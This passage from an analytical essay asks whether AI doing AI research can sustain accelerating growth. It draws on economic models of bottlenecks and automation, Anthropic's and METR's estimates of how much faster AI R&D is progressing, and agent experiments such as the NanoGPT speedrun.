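Trammell says that the biases of today's AI copies are highly correlated, but gives no measurements. Older systems provide some direct evidence. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several research topics, and only about 200 per topic were not near-duplicates of others. Human experts still rated the best AI ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, so the model's problem was a lack of variety across ideas rather than a lack of originality in each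 one.

Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite a study by Hao and colleagues of papers published between 1980 and 2025. In that study, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics narrowed by almost 5%. More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference in output.

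AI can also widen research. Hill and Stein found that after the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research shifted towards proteins whose structures had previously been unavailable.

In both of these studies, people still chose what to work on. Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to train AI systems to think more differently from one another than people do, because artificial neural networks are far easier to change than human brains. That is plausible, but it would take deliberate effort, whereas human researchers differ without anyone arranging it.

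### Tasks that still need people

The models in the previous section treated tasks that machines can't do as weak links, which limit total output however cheap everything else becomes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use American data to estimate how much weak links have mattered so far. They split productivity growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + machines' share of costs × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

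The baseline covers people getting better at their own tasks and anything else that affects all tasks. For private business between 1950 and 2023, the baseline was at most −0.1% a year. Machines accounted for 35% of costs, and they improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these give the measured growth rate of about 1.2% a year.

Jones and Tonetti then found that 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task after 1950. As machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become cheap and make up less of total cost, so further improvement matters less. For example, computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since around 2000, even though computing power grew enormously.

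The weakest part of this accounting is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one. By this measure, machines did about a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data are consistent with automation having mattered little. The result also depends on σ, which here measures how easily one task can replace another. Their main value is 0.3. The lost growth is 57% when σ is 0.1 and 134% when it is 0.5. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen.

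They use the same approach to ask how much the economy would gain from unlimited software. Software makes up about 2% of American output. When σ is 0.5, the formula for output is simple:

1 / output = software term + term for everything else

Each term's share of the total equals its share of costs, so software contributes 2%. If software becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero and the total falls to 98% of what it was. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. For other values of σ, output rises by a factor of

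(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of output that becomes unlimited.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software (s = 2%) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (s = one-third) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The example illustrates how being extremely good at one thing may not make an economy much richer. But it measures a one-off gain from the tasks software already does. With unlimited software, people would also use it for research and for work it doesn't do today. By Jones and Tonetti's own accounting, most past growth came from giving machines new tasks.

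The paper's projections include this spread of automation, in research as well as in ordinary production. If automation continues as it has in American business as a whole, economic growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its numbers may change.

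The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises an earlier draft. It argues that companies would direct research at whichever tasks were holding them up, whereas in the model new ideas improve machines across all tasks. It also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human workforce. Estimates from the past 40 years or more might not apply to such workers. The post concedes that suggesting changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

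Jones and Tonetti's own arithmetic shows how sensitive the result is to the speed of automation. They approximate the strength of the feedback as

(improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

where the automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Above 1, growth eventually becomes explosive. People improve by 0.5% a year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose by judgement, and output grows 3%. At the historical automation rate of 1.7%, the result is 0.98. At 4%, the rate in the computer industry, it is 2.1. The threshold is an automation rate of about 1.75%, barely above the historical one.

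At 1.7% a year, machines would take over half of the remaining tasks in about 41 years, and at 4% in about 17. Davidson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which fast enough automation overcomes weak links. Weak links are therefore a strong argument against an immediate explosion, but not against continued growth or a later acceleration. Chan and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks will slow progress.

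### Trials, training runs and data

Some fields have more severe bottlenecks than others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on a field, from cancer treatment to software, depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight years to test in patients. Even if artificial researchers could design it instantly, the total would only fall from 12 years to eight. The testing time wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of new drugs per year, because companies can test many at once if they have enough patients and money. But if each design depends on the results of the previous trial, the testing time limits the growth rate. If each eight-year trial brings a 20% improvement, growth can't exceed about 2.3% a year. If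 ten such improvements were independent and could be combined, testing them all at once would bring a sixfold gain in the same eight years.

Training is a slow step in AI research. Chan and colleagues report that it can take three months or more for a leading model. If training each model can't begin until the previous one is finished, there can be at most four generations a year. That would still allow a 16-fold improvement each year if every generation were twice as good as the last. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training, or find methods that need less training for the same result. It is unknown how much these workarounds can help.

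Data may run short sooner. According to Chan and colleagues, the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can produce their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. The same approach suits much of AI research, because a system can change a program and measure whether the program improves. It works less well in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

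One researcher in Forethought's interviews made a similar point about robotics and fusion reactors, which need measurements from the physical world. The researcher suggested that artificial researchers concentrate on getting those measurements faster, perhaps by designing new kinds of laboratory. Progress would then depend partly on how quickly people and machines could build the laboratories.

### Would companies choose easier research?

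Artificial researchers could also slow progress by changing which projects are worth paying for. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, companies create ideas by combining existing ones. Combining ideas from distant fields, such as physics and finance, succeeds less often than combining similar ideas but brings a larger improvement when it does.

AI makes it relatively easier to combine distant ideas, which encourages ambitious research. But it also helps competitors, which shortens monopolies, as in the model that Trammell and Korinek describe. A breakthrough shortens its creator's monopoly further because it opens up more opportunities for competitors. Once AI does enough of the research, companies may therefore prefer small, safe improvements.

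Growth in knowledge depends on the number of discoveries and the size of each. One discovery a year that improves technology by 20% gives continuously compounded growth of about 18%. Three discoveries a year of 5% each give only about 15%, so growth can slow even as discoveries become more frequent, if each one is smaller.

With the model's main parameter values, companies are most ambitious when AI does about 80% of research tasks, but knowledge growth keeps rising beyond that point. Growth slows only with an alternative set of values, in which breakthroughs are larger but help competitors more, and new companies enter research more readily. It then peaks when AI does about 70% of the tasks.

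The result assumes that people always do some of the research and that the price of AI rises in step with knowledge, so AI never becomes cheaper relative to human researchers. It also assumes that breakthroughs give competitors extra opportunities. Otherwise, more automation would never make companies less ambitious. The parameter values are illustrative, not estimated from data, so the model shows that such a slowdown is possible but not that it is likely. Even past the peak, knowledge keeps growing exponentially, but at a lower rate. Longer-lasting patents might restore some of the incentive for ambitious work.

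### Which limits would end exponential growth?

The long-run effect of a limit depends mainly on whether the scarce input keeps growing. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and the scarce input is computing for experiments, which grows 30% a year. Software then also improves 30% a year, however many artificial researchers there are. If computing stops growing, the growth rate of software halves in a little over three years and keeps falling.

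| Limit | Most likely effect | When it would end exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and trials that can run side by side | Delay | If each round takes longer than the last |
| Long training runs | Delay, or a cap on the rate if each model has to wait for the last | If runs keep getting longer without bringing larger gains |
| Shortage of data | Delay where AI can check its own work, a cap on the rate elsewhere | If researchers can't collect or generate enough new data |
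| Computing for experiments | Cap on the rate | If computing stops growing, or experiments grow as fast as computing does |
| Dividing and coordinating the work | Cap on the rate | If coordination improves more slowly than research gets harder |
| Companies choosing easier projects | Lower rate | Not in the published model |
| Tasks that need people | Delay while machines take them over | If some tasks always need people, whose number and ability stay fixed |

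The middle column is a judgement, because nobody has measured most of these limits with artificial researchers. Even with a cap on its rate, growth could still be faster than it was when people did the research.

The clearest way for growth to end is if some tasks always need people, because better machines can't remove that limit. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, if machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and people had to do the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Growth per person would then slow to the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If people didn't improve at all, growth would stop.

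If tasks that only people can do were going to limit growth, it might take a very long time to find out. In a projection that continues past trends in American business, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy where people always do 3% of tasks with one where machines eventually do everything. Growth slows in the first and explodes in the second, but their growth rates are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

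## What has happened so far as AI has taken over research work?

By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic and led about a quarter of the company's research work under human supervision. Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but most of the evidence for this is secret. Released models across the industry have kept improving at roughly the rate of the previous two years. A rough calculation suggests that AI doesn't yet speed up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though small changes in the calculation's inputs would reverse that result.

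### How much research work AI does

AI companies produce almost all the figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024.

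Code is only part of research, so in September Anthropic published an index that covers other tasks too. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that it rates each kind of task on a scale of automation levels (AL) developed by Epoch AI:

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Works with no person involved | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
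| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large chunks of the work under close direction | Over 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Does less than this, or nothing | Under 10% |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. By August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

Anthropic used its own models to make the index's ratings, which is an obvious weakness. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. The index also measures who does the work, not how much the work achieves. If the 26% consists mostly of easy tasks, it may account for much less than 26% of the progress.

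OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

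OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues treat this growth as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, and OpenAI did not say how large it had become. The figure also doesn't measure how much the AI's work contributes to research.

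### More output or faster progress?

An eightfold increase in code doesn't imply an eightfold increase in research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimated the effect on research. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if each line of code was as useful as it had been before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

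The effect of extra code on research output depends on how useful the code is. Suppose that coding and everything else contribute equally to research, and that everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If each line is worth only half as much as before, perhaps because AI writes longer programs or people ask for things they wouldn't previously have bothered with, research output doubles. If each line is worth an eighth as much, output doesn't rise at all.

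The same problem affects surveys. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. These can differ because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may not be worth a week's work. Respondents put their gains at between 1.4 and 2 times.

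Researchers at Anthropic reported a larger gain, of about four times, in a survey for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model put the gain at about 12 times, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

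People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but thought it had sped them up. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. METR considers the October polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

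### Continuing a project that people started

A better test is to have AI work on a problem for which we know how much effort human progress took. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. When it began in May 2024, training took 45 minutes. By July 2026, contributors had set 82 records and made training about 33 times as fast.

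METR (2026) classified the ideas behind the first 31-fold of this speed-up. Ideas imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and newly invented ideas only 1.6 times. (Multiplying these factors gives the 31-fold total, apart from rounding.) Invented ideas therefore account for about a seventh of the progress, measured in doublings. An AI agent shared credit with a person for four of the records.

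In July, METR (2026) had six AI models continue from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds. Two of the contest's most prolific contributors said in interviews that a further 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

METR compared the models with people by estimating an "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which an AI agent achieves more than people would for the same money. Suppose an agent spends $1,000 to make training 2% faster and then finds no further improvements. If people would need $5,000 to achieve the same speedup, the agent's horizon is $5,000.

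The actual horizons were between zero and $3,000, although METR spent more than $10,000. The apparent progress by the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, was random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Even for the best models, METR thought only about 70% of the changes were good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept.

These are small gains for a project of this size. At $2,500 for each 1%, the whole 33-fold speed-up would have cost almost $900,000. The agents spent most of their budget on experiments, which they probably ran inefficiently. METR thinks a better setup would have reduced the cost but probably wouldn't have produced larger gains.

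In the human record since January 2025, each contribution has produced roughly the same percentage improvement and seems to have taken about the same effort. If that is right, ideas have not been getting harder to find in this project (β is close to zero), unlike in the longer records of chips and crops. METR found this surprising, and it gives the result little weight because the effort estimates come from the two interviews and a language model.

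The study also leaves out the most common way of using AI in research. As The Decoder points out, it tested only AI working alone, and people working with AI might do much better than either people or AI alone. The study is also already out of date. When the AI company Prime Intellect ran newer models on a version of the contest without internet access, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the others. They chose better experiments, ran them more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. But no model produced a fundamentally new method, and the best runs combined techniques similar to ones already in the literature.

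### Picking the low apples

Why would an agent that beats people for the first $3,000 fall behind them afterwards? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare it to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. In their model,

share of improvements still to be found = h × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

where h is the share that the agent can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are how quickly each finds improvements. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

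Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the improvements and finds them five times as quickly as people do:

| Units of spending | Found by people alone | Found by the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% |
| 2 | 18% | 25% |
| 5 | 39% | 37% |
| 10 | 63% | 40% |
| 20 | 86% | 40% |

The agent is ahead of people at first, but doubling its budget from 10 units to 20 yields almost no further improvements. The best plan is to spend about two units on the agent and then switch to people. With a total budget of 10 units, this plan finds 66% of the improvements, compared with 63% for people alone. An agent can therefore look much better than people in a short test but add little to a long project.

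Much of the evidence up to spring 2026 fits this account. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, had an agent work for two days on training code he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together made training about 11% faster. He described the improvements as real but not groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT contest, one agent's contribution saved 1.2% of the training time and another's saved 0.9%. A human contributor's new training method, Muon, had saved 21%, and other developers have since used it to train much larger models.

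Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents could then contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before getting stuck. They note that running an agent twice doesn't double its contribution.

In the usual growth models, better AI makes research permanently faster. In the apple-picking model, each new AI system causes a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the pace that people set. If new systems arrive every few months, these jumps could still add up to smooth and rapid growth. Whether the process can sustain itself depends on how many improvements are slightly too hard for the current system, because making those improvements makes the next system more capable.

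The model divides improvements into ones that agents can find and ones they can't, so it leaves out work that people and AI do together. It also assumes that human discoveries don't lead to new improvements that agents can find. Because of these simplifications, it describes an agent working alone better than it describes a whole AI company.

### Research without a clear score

Agents can measure their progress on the NanoGPT program by its speed, but most research has no such score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research of this kind. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same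 outcome.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. But the agents failed after the engineering had succeeded, which suggests they were better at engineering than at deciding what was worth doing or whether the evidence supported their conclusions.

Other results suggest that AI is also improving at such decisions. Favaro and Clark compared the choices that Claude and human researchers made at various points in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is some of the best evidence that research judgement will not remain a human speciality for long. However, choosing the next step in a project that people have set up is easier than choosing the project.

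Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) went further and gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which is how to train a strong AI model on a weaker model's answers without passing on the weaker model's mistakes. Two human researchers spent a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance lost by training on those answers. The agents recovered 97% within another five days. But when Anthropic tried their method on one of its production models, it did not significantly improve performance.

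The strongest results so far are in mathematics. In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped solve about 50 of a well-known collection of open problems, mostly the easiest, and that about 600 remained. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with computer-checked proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians will need time to judge the results' importance, but AI had clearly got well beyond the easiest problems within a few months.

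In the safety experiment and in much of the mathematics, a computer could check the answer quickly. METR (2026) found the same pattern inside AI companies. When progress was easy to check, as in finding security flaws or making a program faster, agents completed software projects that would have taken experts days or weeks.

### Has the trend bent?

If AI were already making research much more productive, AI systems should be improving faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

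A steady rise in this index is a form of exponential growth. Among the models Epoch AI has scored, using ten times as much computing for training adds about 15 points. A gain of 15 points a year is therefore like multiplying computing by ten every year, through some combination of more hardware and better algorithms. If the index's trend bends upwards, growth is accelerating.

The trend did steepen in 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. The rate has been fairly steady since. A later estimate puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 16 points a year. The acceleration came before AI wrote much of the companies' code, so AI doing AI research is unlikely to have caused it.

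Released models show what AI companies could do some months ago, but Anthropic can also measure models it hasn't released. In September 2026, it reported in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model, that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR reached a different conclusion in November, after spending 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

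Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, give the main estimates:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, using Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
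| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

METR's figure is higher than the system card's because METR's includes newer, unreleased models. METR is confident that the company had not simply started increasing its training compute faster. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, though it is much less sure of this figure and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

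This is the best evidence so far that artificial researchers have raised the growth rate of a technology, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing the causes would help competitors go faster too.

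The public evidence is weaker. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's released models show only a single step up, at Claude Mythos, and that the trend looks different when unreleased models are included. That step could come from one unusually large model. METR also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other abilities. If growth before October 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like acceleration.

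The steady ECI trend and METR's estimate don't necessarily conflict, because the ECI trend follows the best released model from any company, while METR studied Anthropic's unreleased models. If METR is right and other companies are speeding up too, the ECI should start to rise noticeably faster in 2027. If it continues to rise at about 15 points a year, either the acceleration was smaller than METR estimated or it was limited to Anthropic.

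Even if the pace has doubled, one year of faster growth isn't enough to tell whether growth will continue at the new rate or the rate will keep rising. METR saw no sign of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months but said it had little confidence in that judgement.

### How productive would researchers have to be?

A doubling of overall progress requires much more than a doubling of research work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the parts that Anthropic removed.

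AI models improve because companies use more computing to train them and researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units while computing still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the original progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

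Better algorithms depend on researchers' work and on computing for experiments. If the two are equally important and can partly replace each other, the work required with the same computing rises with the square of the pace of discovery. Doubling the pace takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the work required keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers must now be getting about ten times as much done.

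The tenfold estimate is close to the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's staff polls, but the match isn't strong evidence, because the polls are unreliable and the estimate depends on a guess about how well work can replace computing. If work were a poor substitute for computing, extra work could raise research effort only up to a ceiling (a doubling, in the earlier example), and it would be hard to explain algorithms improving 2.5 or three times as fast. So if METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, a shortage of computing for experiments has limited research less than some economists feared.

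### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding people and computers. Their paper came out in September, before METR's assessment. It multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI

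The feedback sustains itself if the product is above 1, which is the condition r > 1 adapted to research that people and AI do together.

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, so the first quantity, the returns to research, is 1. They base the third on the relationship between computing and the ECI. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computing, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 ECI points, which gives a value of 6.5 in their units. Feedback therefore sustains itself if the second quantity is at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

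Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. For the feedback to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured this effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use the survey in which Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4), well short of 15%.

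A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, would imply only about 4% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it describes only people's own work, and research also depends on computing for experiments.

However, the threshold of 15% is no more certain than the 9%. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. This table recalculates the threshold for each, with research inputs still tripling every year:

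| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (training small models) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (training the largest models) | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calculation) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, highest estimate) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Other corrections would raise the threshold. Companies' research inputs may have been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, given how quickly OpenAI has increased its use of coding agents. If so, the same progress implies lower returns, and the threshold rises from 15% to 23%. Some algorithmic improvements also work only in very large models, so if computing power stopped growing, better algorithms would add less to AI's abilities than the calculation assumes.

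The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became far more useful, so it could be below the threshold even if the gain per point from the latest models was above it. For example, if the first 8 of the 16 points raised productivity 1.25-fold and the last 8 raised it 3.2-fold, the total would still be fourfold, but each point would have added about 3% in the first half and almost 16% in the second.

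Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising in this way, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The October polls at Anthropic might also be evidence of this. If the newest internal model really doubled the gains that staff had reported with Mythos 5, that doubling would pass the 15% threshold only if the two models were less than five points apart.

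In a later note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find any of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better data could narrow the range considerably. AI companies know how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI agents, but they haven't published the figures.

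If the 9% is roughly right, the feedback has a little over half the strength needed to sustain itself. That would still be enough to explain a large speed-up. In the same model, feedback at half the required strength eventually makes algorithms improve at least twice as fast as without it, provided companies keep adding people and computers at the usual rate.
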